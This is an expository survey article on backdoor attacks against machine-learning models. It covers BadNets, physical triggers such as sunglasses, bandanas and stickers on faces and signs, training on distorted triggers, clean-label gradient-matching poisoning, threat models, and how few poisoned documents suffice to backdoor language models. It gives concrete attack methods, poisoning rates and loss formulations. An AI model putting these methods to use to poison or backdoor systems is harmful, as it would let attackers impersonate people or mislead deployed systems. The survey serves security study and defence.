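# Backdoor attacks adapted to physical triggers, transfer learning and other deployment settings

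## What is a backdoor attack, and what does the setting change?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a block of altered pixels, a sticker, a sound or a phrase. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so the usual check, measuring accuracy on held-out examples, gives little or no warning. Most research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. The attacker usually wants the classifier to give every triggered input the same wrong label, which the attacker chooses and which is called the target label. For example, a sign-reading system with a backdoor could recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a particular sticky note on it.

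Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering or adding some of the examples on which the model trains. The poisoning rate is the share of examples they touch: 500 altered images in a set of 50,000 make a rate of 1%. Two further numbers describe the result. Write $f$ for the trained model, $x$ for a test input with true label $y$, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target label. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, then define

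$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \Pr[f(T(x))=t].$$

The attacker wants both to be high. ASR is a cruder measure than it looks, but it is the usual one.

In dirty-label poisoning, the altered examples carry wrong labels, such as a stop sign with a sticker labelled "speed limit", and a person looking through the data can spot the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look right to a human checker. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one method that starts with images that really belong to the target class. The attacker distorts them so that their natural features are less useful to the network, then adds the trigger, and the network learns to rely on the trigger instead. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks (2025) that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples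 than dirty-label ones, though it considers them the more realistic threat.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until a model that nobody has tampered with gets them wrong. Both attacks can involve a sticker on a stop sign. The maker of an adversarial sticker searches for a pattern that fools the existing model, often by querying it many times, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and gets the model trained to respond to it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that a backdoor triggered by a simple pixel pattern is hardly worth the access to training it requires, since a universal adversarial patch has the same effect without that access. The advantage of a backdoor is that the attacker can choose the trigger. It can be a single pixel, or something that already occurs in ordinary inputs,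 such as a particular name in a film review, in which case nobody has to tamper with the input.

Ordinary data poisoning has other aims. In NIST's terms, availability poisoning makes the model worse on all inputs, which usually shows up in its performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few inputs that the attacker selected in advance. A backdoor works on any input that receives the trigger, so NIST calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. That claim is slightly too strong, because an attacker may not need to control the test data if the trigger occurs naturally, like the name in the review.

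### The first experiments

The field starts with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a large network was expensive, and many users paid a cloud company to do it. *BadNets* considers a user who sends a training set and a network design to an outside trainer, gets back trained weights, and tests them on private examples before accepting them. A dishonest trainer can do anything during training, including adding data or setting weights by hand, but cannot change the design or see the private examples.

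Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They added the trigger to copies of some training images, changed the copies' labels and retrained the network. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder variant, the network had to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. It failed on 0.56% of triggered images, while its error on clean images averaged 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned images. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training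 set.

The second test used a detector that finds US traffic signs in images and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues pasted it digitally onto the lower part of the sign and scaled it in proportion to the sign. The detector classified stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, close to the 90.0% of a detector without the backdoor.

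Accuracy fell further in one class than those averages suggest. On clean speed-limit signs, the class assigned to the poisoned stop signs, it fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb trigger and by four to five points with the other two. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

Another version of the attack counted any wrong label as a success. The backdoored detector's accuracy on signs with the yellow square dropped to 1.3%. The square also lowered the accuracy of the detector without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%. This eight-point drop is the baseline trigger effect, the change that the same trigger causes in a model without a backdoor, and only the rest of the backdoored detector's drop can be attributed to the backdoor.

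Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, even though its training had used only squares pasted into images. This was one photograph of one sign, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work at other distances, at other angles or in other weather. In the same paper, they retrained the US network for Swedish signs, and part of the trigger's effect survived.

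### Why one network can fit both tasks

Training adjusts a model's weights, $\theta$, to make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. A backdoored model has two losses to keep small at once:

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)}_{\text{clean loss}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

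Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the attack. When an attacker only poisons data, the poisoned examples in the training set supply the second term, and Li and colleagues show that $\lambda$ then equals the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. An attacker who controls the training code can weight the two terms directly. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the malicious code creates triggered inputs during training and computes the weights of the two terms from their gradients (the directions in which each loss would move the model). The attacker does not need to see the data or the finished model.

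The second term does little harm to the first because the two require different outputs only when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues explain this with two hypothetical networks, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the trigger, joined by a final layer that lets the detector override the classifier. The attacker is not allowed to add parts to the user's architecture, but training can find weights that make it behave like the combined networks. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger in their digit networks, and three groups of neurons much deeper in their sign network that were active only when the trigger was present.

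A backdoor requires spare capacity in the model. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. If the corner pixel is dark in every clean image, its weight never affects the answer on those images, so the clean data don't constrain it. Poisoned examples can then push the weight until a bright corner pixel outweighs all the others. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a general version of this for two-class problems. It defines memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of separate groups of unnatural inputs that a model can label in any way while still classifying real data correctly, and shows that within its framework this capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction makes a good trigger. The paper also describes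 a case with too little spare capacity, in which the designer limits the size of the weights and the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes. No allowed classifier then fits both the clean data and a sufficiently large set of poisoned data, and the remaining training error reveals the attack.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor geometrically. The network represents each input as a point in a feature space, and training creates a region of that space that maps to the target label. Adding the trigger to an input moves its point into that region. Other patterns can do the same, so teaching a model to ignore the original trigger may leave the backdoor in place.

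The amount of poison an attack needs is less settled than the basic mechanism. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved a model with a single artificial neuron that separates two clouds of points. The poison changes clean accuracy only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share, so at low poisoning rates the user's accuracy test shows almost no change. They also calculated how strong, and therefore how visible, the trigger must be. With a hundredth of the poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's internal features stay fixed during training, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its features, as modern networks do. The second figure is lower because training builds a dedicated detector for the trigger. Experiments on MNIST and other small image collections showed the same gap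 between the two kinds of training.

Work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using a trigger phrase meant to make them produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A hundred documents were not enough. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 161 runs of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set) on Qwen3-4B. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

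The two thresholds differ, so neither is a general constant. The share of poisoned data still matters for concealment. In *SilentCall*, the harmless data kept the backdoor tied to its trigger, and in Gu and colleagues' digit experiment, the error on clean images rose with the proportion of poisoned images. A poisoning rate is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset.

### The assumptions behind the original attack

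Apart from the single photograph, the outsourced sign experiment took place under conditions convenient for the attacker. The trigger was digitally pasted into the test images just as it was in training. The user ran the weights as delivered, at full precision. "Speed limit" was already one of the network's output classes, the attacker wanted only one wrong label per sign, and the attacker ran all of the training. Deployed systems often don't meet at least one of these conditions.

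| Assumption | Setting that breaks it | What changes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger reaches the model unaltered | A camera or microphone stands between trigger and model | Distance, angle, light and noise change the trigger on its way in |
| One wrong label is enough | Object detectors; vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements | The aim may be a missing object or a wrong movement, and success needs another measure |
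| Nobody retrains the model | Transfer learning, where a student model reuses part of a pre-trained teacher | Retraining can weaken or overwrite the backdoor |
| The target label already exists | Teachers and shared encoders (models that turn raw input into features), published before the final task is known | The attack has to act on features instead of a label |
| The weights keep their precision | Quantization, the rounding of weights for cheaper hardware | Rounding can erase a backdoor, or activate a dormant one |
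| The attacker controls enough of the training | Federated learning, where a server averages updates from many participants | Honest updates dilute the malicious ones |

Several rows can apply to one system. A backdoor in a published encoder may have to survive retraining and then rounding, and its trigger may then have to be recognized through a camera. A broken assumption can also help the attacker. In the quantization row, for example, a backdoor that does nothing until the weights are rounded will pass tests on the full-precision model.

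### Who the attacker is

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, controls and wants. The weakest attacker commonly assumed is a data supplier. In *SCR* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned images, the supplier can alter some of the images and, where the attack requires it, their labels, but cannot control the model or the training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes that the supplier can change anything in the dataset but knows nothing about the model that will be trained on it. For language models, the supplier could be anyone who can edit pages on the public web. Souly and colleagues also mention infiltrated contractors who write fine-tuning data, and say the feasibility of that route is less well studied.

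It is unclear how often these attacks happen. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world, and the cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from material that outsiders submitted, and NIST does not describe any of the incidents as a backdoor.

A model publisher has far more power. This attacker trains the model, chooses the data and the loss, and releases the finished weights, but doesn't control what the user does next, such as retraining the model or filtering its inputs. The dishonest cloud trainer of 2017 has similar power, except that the user fixes the design. Publishers matter because reuse is common. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey in which 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tune third-party models and only 24.3%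 said they use none. Of the 32 backdoor papers the study examined, 12 dealt with this situation.

Li and colleagues observe that defenders have fewer options in settings where attackers have more. Someone who downloads a dataset can clean it, watch the training and inspect the resulting model. A user who downloads only the model can still examine or retrain it, but one who reaches it through a company's online interface can do little except screen the inputs. A model's publisher can also use attacks designed for a data supplier, so a defence that assumes access to the training data may not apply.

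A training participant is one of the many members of a federated learning scheme. They control their own data and can send the server any update they like, but they do not control the other participants or the server's rule for combining updates. NIST classes an attack through the update as model poisoning because the attacker manipulates the model's parameters directly, without having to alter the data.

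The last kind of attacker can access the stored weights and may have had no part in the training. Li and colleagues describe an attack that planted a backdoor in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that held its weights in memory. Later attacks, which Abbasi and colleagues survey, need only one flipped bit. In one of these, the attacker also publishes the model, and trains it to appear benign until a single flip after deployment activates the backdoor. Cleaning the training data does nothing against such an attack, and checking the weights before installation can't detect a flip made later.

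## How can an ordinary object seen by a camera work as a trigger?

To use a digital trigger, an attacker needs access to the software between the camera and the model so that they can change the image before the model receives it. A physical trigger doesn't require this access, because the attacker can put on a pair of sunglasses or stick a note on a sign and the camera will record it. But the attacker then loses control over the pixels. Gu and colleagues photographed a Post-it note on a stop sign and showed that a backdoor trained on squares pasted into images can respond to a real note. Later experiments measured how often that happens and under what conditions.

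### What a camera does to a trigger

The same sticker produces different pixels in every photograph. At twice the distance, it covers about a quarter as many pixels. If the wearer turns their head, the sticker's outline narrows and it moves to another part of the frame. Lighting changes its brightness and colour, poor focus or movement blurs its edges, the sensor adds random noise, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Many systems then process the photograph. A face-recognition system typically finds and crops the face, then rotates and rescales it until the eyes sit at fixed positions. This removes some of the variation but can also damage the trigger.

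*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) measured how much variation in the trigger a backdoor tolerates when the trigger was always the same in training. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and a trigger made of a three-by-three square of black and grey pixels in one corner. The ASR was 100% with the trigger in its training position, but fell below 50% when the trigger was moved by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the ASR sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

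The linear classifier described earlier, whose backdoor is the weight on one corner pixel, shows why a trigger's position can matter so much. If the bright pixel lands beside the corner, it is multiplied by an ordinary weight and the backdoor doesn't activate. Deep networks are less sensitive to position, but when every poisoned image has the trigger in the same place, the loss doesn't require the network to recognise it elsewhere. A shift of two or three pixels is also larger than it sounds, because the same fraction of the width would be about 14 to 21 pixels in the 224-pixel images common in face recognition.

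Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, found a backdoor that was less sensitive to distortion of its trigger. They tested a face-recognition network, trained to recognize 2,622 people, that other researchers had already backdoored using a square pattern derived from the network. The ASR was 89% with the square as trained. Moving the square or covering part of it reduced the ASR most, and shrinking it reduced the ASR much more than enlarging it. Changing its sharpness had almost no effect, and compressing the finished image as a JPEG usually changed the ASR by no more than about one percentage point. The ASR stayed at or above 50% under every distortion too slight for a person to notice. The square was large enough to cover the mouth in some photographs, which may partly explain why it withstood distortion better than a nine-pixel patch.

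They then printed the square and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam, at positions marked on the screen. The printed and digital squares had similar attack success rates in the same positions, although the network was generally less confident with the printed ones.

*Trembling triggers* also shows that the ASR can overstate a trigger's effect. In a second backdoored network, which estimates a person's age range, the ASR never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. The original network was only about 55% accurate, and after poisoning, almost all of its mistakes were predictions of the target label. A good part of its ASR therefore came from ordinary errors.

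### Training on distorted triggers

An attacker can prepare a backdoor for the camera by distorting the poisoned images during training. Let $R$ be a collection of random transformations, such as shifts, rotations and changes of brightness, and let $r$ be one of them drawn at random. The clean loss stays as it was, and the attack loss becomes an average over the draws:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(r(T(x))),\,t\big)$$

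Averaging over every possible distortion would take too long, so Li and colleagues sample one transformation for each poisoned image every time it comes up in training. Over many passes, the network trains on the trigger in many positions and sizes. Weights that respond only to one exact patch of pixels then produce a high loss, so training changes them.

In tests on small images, mirroring an image from left to right moved the trigger to the opposite corner and cut the ASR of the ordinary backdoor from 100% to about 1%. After training with random mirroring and shrinking, the ASR on mirrored images was 100%. However, for one attack that poisoned fewer images, this training lowered the ASR on undistorted images from 95.6% to 86.0% in one of the two networks tested.

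Li and colleagues also printed some of the poisoned images and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained on transformed triggers gave the target label every time, while the ordinary backdoor failed. The demonstration was small, and a flat print of a whole image is an easier case than an object in a real scene.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea on a network that recognises people. Its method, physical transformations for backdoors (PTB), uses five distortions: scaling the image to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size, tilting it by up to 90 degrees to imitate a change of camera angle, rotating it in the plane, changing its brightness, and adding noise. In each round of training, a poisoned image has a 50% chance of staying unchanged, so that the backdoor also works when the trigger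 isn't distorted. The network was trained on 10,000 images to recognise 100 people, and 50 poisoned images (0.5%) were enough for a strong attack. The triggers were a black square six centimetres wide, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses.

For each setting, Xue and colleagues trained the backdoor five times, each time with a different target person, and tested it on 20 photographs. In the simple scene, the attacker faced the camera under good conditions. The complex scene combined several of the difficulties above.

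| Trigger | Simple scene, without PTB | Simple scene, with PTB | Complex scene, without PTB | Complex scene, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

Without PTB, an attack that succeeded almost every time in good conditions rarely worked in poor ones. With 50 poisoned images, the attack success rate for one target in the complex scene was 15% without PTB and 90% with it. Doubling the number of poisoned images to 100 still left the rate low without PTB. In *PTB*, Xue, He and colleagues (2022) reported similar gains on a second collection of faces, where success rates rose from between 13% and 21% to between 78% and 86%.

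With only 20 photographs per setting, each photograph changes the result by five percentage points, and the results for individual targets in the complex scene ranged from 60% to 95% with PTB. The averages also don't show which of the difficulties weakens the attack most. The improvement is large enough to leave little doubt that the method works, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Xue and colleagues describe their attacker as a data supplier, but PTB applies new distortions in every round of training, which a supplier does not control. A supplier could get some of the same benefit by submitting photographs taken from many angles and distances. The model's owner may also unknowingly help the attacker, because developers routinely shift, rotate and mirror training images to improve accuracy, and these changes apply to the poisoned images as well.

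### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, trained their face-recognition networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to a tenth of the image. Their triggers were ordinary objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Ten volunteers posed with and without each object, indoors and outdoors, for 2,670 photographs with a trigger and 535 without one.

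The attacker in this study was a data supplier. For each attack, Wenger and colleagues chose one object as the trigger and one volunteer as the target, then used the target's name as the label for photographs of people wearing the object. They took three networks already trained on a large collection of faces (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50) and retrained their last layers to recognise the ten volunteers. Each percentage below is an average over the ten possible targets at a poisoning rate of 25%, with the accuracy on clean photographs in brackets.

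| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

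Networks without a backdoor score about 10% on the same measure, as expected when one person in ten is the target. All seven objects scored far higher. The paper's summary says every object except the earrings scored above 90%, but the white tape did not reach that level on DenseNet. The summary also calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for VGG16, but the dots and both tattoos lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by about nine percentage points. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might have questioned that drop.

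Wenger and colleagues also tested the attack on lower-quality images by adding blur, compression and noise to the test photographs, without changing the training data. The sunglasses and the bandana, the two larger objects, kept a high ASR even where the network had begun to misidentify people in clean photographs. For some of the smaller triggers, the ASR and the clean accuracy declined together. In a separate test, they filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new location with a different phone. They used standard software to extract the faces from the video, and the ASR on those faces was 95%.

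### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were a poor trigger at every poisoning rate. On VGG16, raising the rate to 40% brought the ASR to only 80% and cut clean accuracy to 75%. Wenger and colleagues suspected the earrings' location. Their class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a network's output, showed that the network relied on the middle of the face even when the photograph included the earrings, so a trigger at the edge of the face had little influence on the result. Size doesn't explain the poor performance, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

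To check, they edited the photographs to put an earring at different distances from the centre of the face, and trained new networks for each position. The ASR fell as the earring moved outwards. On VGG16, it was 99% with the earring in the middle of the face and 69% with it at the ears. Moving the other objects down to the neck also lowered the ASR, from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses.

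The drop in clean accuracy has a related cause. If the network barely uses the region around the ears, it can hardly distinguish a photograph of someone wearing earrings from an ordinary photograph of the same person, yet the photograph with earrings is labeled as the target. Training can then reduce the loss only by linking some of that person's facial features to the target. Clean photographs contain those features too, and when the network misclassified clean photographs, it mostly chose the target label.

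The results for the other two networks complicate the explanation. DenseNet still had an ASR of 100% with sunglasses at the neck and 95% with the bandana there, but its clean accuracy fell to 82% and 64%, respectively. It evidently could learn a trigger away from the face, though the drop in clean accuracy would make the attack easy to notice. On ResNet50, both the ASR and the clean accuracy fell. The experiments therefore support putting the trigger on the face in practice, but they don't show that a network can't use one elsewhere.

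### Attackers with less data

Poisoning 25% of the photographs of every person in the dataset would be hard for an outsider. Wenger and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who supplies the photographs of only some people, as a dishonest crowdworker might. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from an existing collection and poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs, which is a much smaller share of the whole dataset. The target was always a public figure, whose photographs the attacker did not alter. The ASR was 100% for the sunglasses, 99% and 97% for the two tattoos, 98% for the bandana, 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. In a further test with up to 500 people, the ASR for the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

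This makes the attack more plausible, but the same ten volunteers wore the triggers in both the training and test photographs. The public figures never wore them. The experiment therefore shows that a small group of contributors could impersonate someone else in the system, but not that a stranger could do so by buying the same sunglasses.

An attacker may also be unable to photograph people wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues photographed sunglasses and a bandana against a plain background, cut them out, pasted them onto clean pictures of faces, and trained networks on the edited pictures. At poisoning rates up to 40%, real sunglasses and bandanas activated these backdoors about as often as pasted ones did. This result agrees with the Post-it photograph and with Pasquini and Böhme's webcam test. Pasting the object into existing pictures also removes most of the labour from the attack.

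### Accidental activation

A block of random pixels almost never appears in an ordinary photograph, but bandanas and similar-looking objects do. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and headbands, and measured how often each activated a backdoor meant for a different object. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. An owner who tested such a system on people in hats would soon notice that it kept giving the same wrong name.

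The sunglasses backdoor was much more selective: the accessories activated it 20% of the time on average. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever activated it. This was because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network had trained on glasses that did not indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

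An attacker can use the same effect deliberately. Adding correctly labelled photographs of volunteers in five other bandanas greatly reduced accidental activations but did not eliminate them. The attacker also needs more photographs and more influence over the training data for this.

### Other objects and more realistic systems

The face experiments show convincingly that a physical object can work as a trigger, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. Xue and colleagues object that the people in them faced the camera at a suitable distance and that the test photographs closely resembled the poisoned training ones. Wenger and colleagues describe their own pictures as mostly straight-on and well lit. The video test changed the location and the camera, but only for one trigger and for people the network had already been trained to recognize.

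The two studies' poisoning rates differ by a factor of 50, but their numbers of poisoned photographs differ only by a factor of about three. Wenger and colleagues' rate of 25% corresponds to about 143 photographs in their small dataset, while Xue and colleagues used 50. A determined contributor could supply either number. Both studies needed wrong labels, and *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) aimed to remove that requirement for faces and animals.

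Wenger and colleagues also ran a small test on another task, using a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger on nine kinds of household object. Attack success rate and clean accuracy both settled at around 90% once more than 5% of the data was poisoned. However, the clean images came from ImageNet, a large public collection, while the researchers took the poisoned ones in their own surroundings. The network may therefore have learned to tell the two sources apart by differences other than the sticker.

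*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) provided a better test two years later, using public image collections that already contain thousands of pictures in which two objects appear together. An attacker could choose one of the objects as the trigger and relabel the pictures that contain it. To find suitable triggers, the researchers drew a graph in which each point is a kind of object and each line is weighted by the number of pictures its two objects share. An object connected to many others, such as jeans, a chair or a wheel, can serve as a trigger for many classes. The researchers then picked classes that rarely appear together, because overlap between classes interferes with training.

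With three such triggers, about ten classes and a poisoning rate of 20%, networks gave the target label for 68% of the pictures containing the trigger. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. The attack failed about one time in three, far more often than with sunglasses on faces, although *Natural Backdoor Datasets* presents these results as strong performance. This is likely because the face networks trained on one particular pair of sunglasses, worn in one place, whereas jeans come in many shapes and can be anywhere in the picture. A broad category like jeans is still a convenient trigger because anyone can supply an example of it.

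Recent attacks still vary the trigger during training. Abbasi and colleagues list triggers of variable size and training with simulated physical noise among current techniques. *DETOUR* (2026), an attack on systems that locate objects in a scene, inserts a coffee mug photographed from several viewpoints at many sizes and positions. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested physical stickers on models that match images with text, bending, rotating and partly covering the stickers. The original *BadNets* method weakened sharply when the sticker was at an angle or the target object was off-centre, consistent with Li and colleagues' results. *BadCLIP++* reports that its method, with a trigger resembling a QR code, held up better, but it bases the comparison on example photographs.

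Wenger's and Xue's networks choose a name from a fixed list of people, which researchers call closed-set recognition. Practical systems are usually open-set. In these, a network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. The system can therefore handle people who were not in the training data, and it has no output label for the attacker to target. The main correction from later work comes from Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), who found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoor methods designed for closed sets perform poorly on open-set systems. They introduced a different training loss that makes backdoors work on these systems, and trained with both physical and digital triggers.

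Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, considered an accomplice who registers with the system while wearing the trigger, after which anyone else wearing it can pass as the accomplice. Poisoned data was enough to train this behaviour without a special loss, and some networks matched every pair of people wearing the trigger.

Those figures are for the recognition network alone. In a complete system, other software first has to find the face, align it and check that it belongs to a live person and not a printed photograph. Le Roux and colleagues inserted triggers digitally before the first of these steps and tested them through the whole system. When the backdoor was in the recognition network, the liveness check let through only about 20% of faces carrying a small patch, the trigger in their tests most like a sticker. A faint wave pattern covering the whole face did better, though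 it is hard to see how someone would wear one. In one system, 79% of faces with the pattern passed the check, and the attack succeeded against the complete system 71% of the time.

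## How are physical triggers and poisoned data hidden from people?

People can usually see a trigger that a camera can record. They may notice the attack before training, when someone checking the data finds mislabelled photographs, or after deployment, when a guard or passer-by sees the trigger itself. Most attacks deal with only one of these risks. For example, an attacker who poisons correctly labelled photographs still has to wear the trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, in front of the camera, and one who marks a road sign with invisible ink may have left mislabelled images of signs in the training data.

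### Poisoned photographs with correct labels

Adding correctly labeled photographs of the target person wearing a trigger, such as sunglasses, avoids wrong labels but usually fails to create a backdoor. The face already predicts the correct label, so the sunglasses add almost nothing. With a wrong label, the face doesn't match, and training reduces the loss mainly by linking the label to the sunglasses. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* reports an attack success rate of 0% for the correctly labeled approach with both sunglasses and a fake beard.

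*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, includes an exception. One target wore black eyeglasses in most of their ordinary photographs. A network trained only on clean data misidentified another volunteer in sunglasses as that target in 26% of photographs. Adding 12 correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses to the training data raised the figure to 75%. The 26% is the trigger's effect without poisoning, but an attacker free to choose the target could look for someone whose usual appearance already resembles the trigger.

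The attack in the 2026 version leaves the trigger out of the training data. The attacker needs photographs of one person, the source (such as an employee), wearing the trigger, and must be able to alter some photographs of the target (such as the company's chief executive). The attacker uses their own computer to calculate how a network's weights would change if it trained on the source's photographs under the target's name. They then make small changes to the target's photographs until training on those moves the weights in nearly the same direction. The idea comes from dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few examples that have much the same effect on a model.

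The study tests three versions, and the most effective overall is gradient matching. Let $g_{\text{trigger}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled trigger photographs, and $g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)$ the gradient on the target's photographs after the attacker adds the pixel changes $\delta$. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to minimise

$$A(\delta) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)\cdot g_{\text{trigger}}}{\|g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)\|\,\|g_{\text{trigger}}\|}$$

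while keeping every change within a set limit, usually 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $A$ is zero when they point the same way. If they matched in direction and size at every step, both sets of photographs would produce the same network. In practice the match is approximate, because the victim's network takes a different path through training. The attacker partly makes up for this by retraining their own copy several times and averaging over several copies.

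The experiments used two networks, one that recognises 100 people and one that recognises 46 animal species. The attack made the animal network classify a cat as another animal when the cat was beside a tennis ball or a phone. The attacker altered at most 30 images, less than 0.3% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the victim retrained all the network's weights.

| Trigger | Trigger visible, correct labels | Trigger visible, wrong labels | Gradient matching: no visible trigger, correct labels |
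|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 0.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 0% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The paper concludes that its attack can outperform one that uses mislabelled photographs, but in this table the lead on the animal triggers is about the size of the variation between runs. The lead was clearer when the victim retrained only the last layer, at 95% against 90% with the tennis ball and 87% against 78% with the phone.

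The test photographs also included the ones the attacker had used to compute the pixel changes, which may have raised the ASR. Dao and colleagues' earlier experiments kept the two sets separate. With the same limit on pixel changes, gradient matching reached an ASR of 98% to 100% for sunglasses across five pairs of people, but only 10% to 36% for the tennis ball across five pairs of animals. These figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones because the method had since been improved. The result for faces seems reliable, but the result for animals is less certain.

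The attacker also has to know the design of the victim's network. Images prepared for ResNet18 gave an ASR of 81.5% on ResNet18 and below 1% on three other designs. Preparing the images on all four designs gave 87% to 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth. The victim's design was always among the four, so these results don't show that the attack works on an unfamiliar one.

It is also unclear whether a person would notice the altered photographs. With the contrast increased, the pixel changes show the outline of the sunglasses. According to the paper, a strict limit on the change to each pixel often leaves visible noise in pictures of faces, and the results in the table used that limit. Smoother changes had a similar ASR on the animals, 74% for the tennis ball and 66% for the phone. The evidence that people would miss the changes consists of example pictures and, in the earlier version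 of the paper, a calculated image-quality score. The published paper reports no test in which people looked for the altered photographs.

### Triggers that appear on demand

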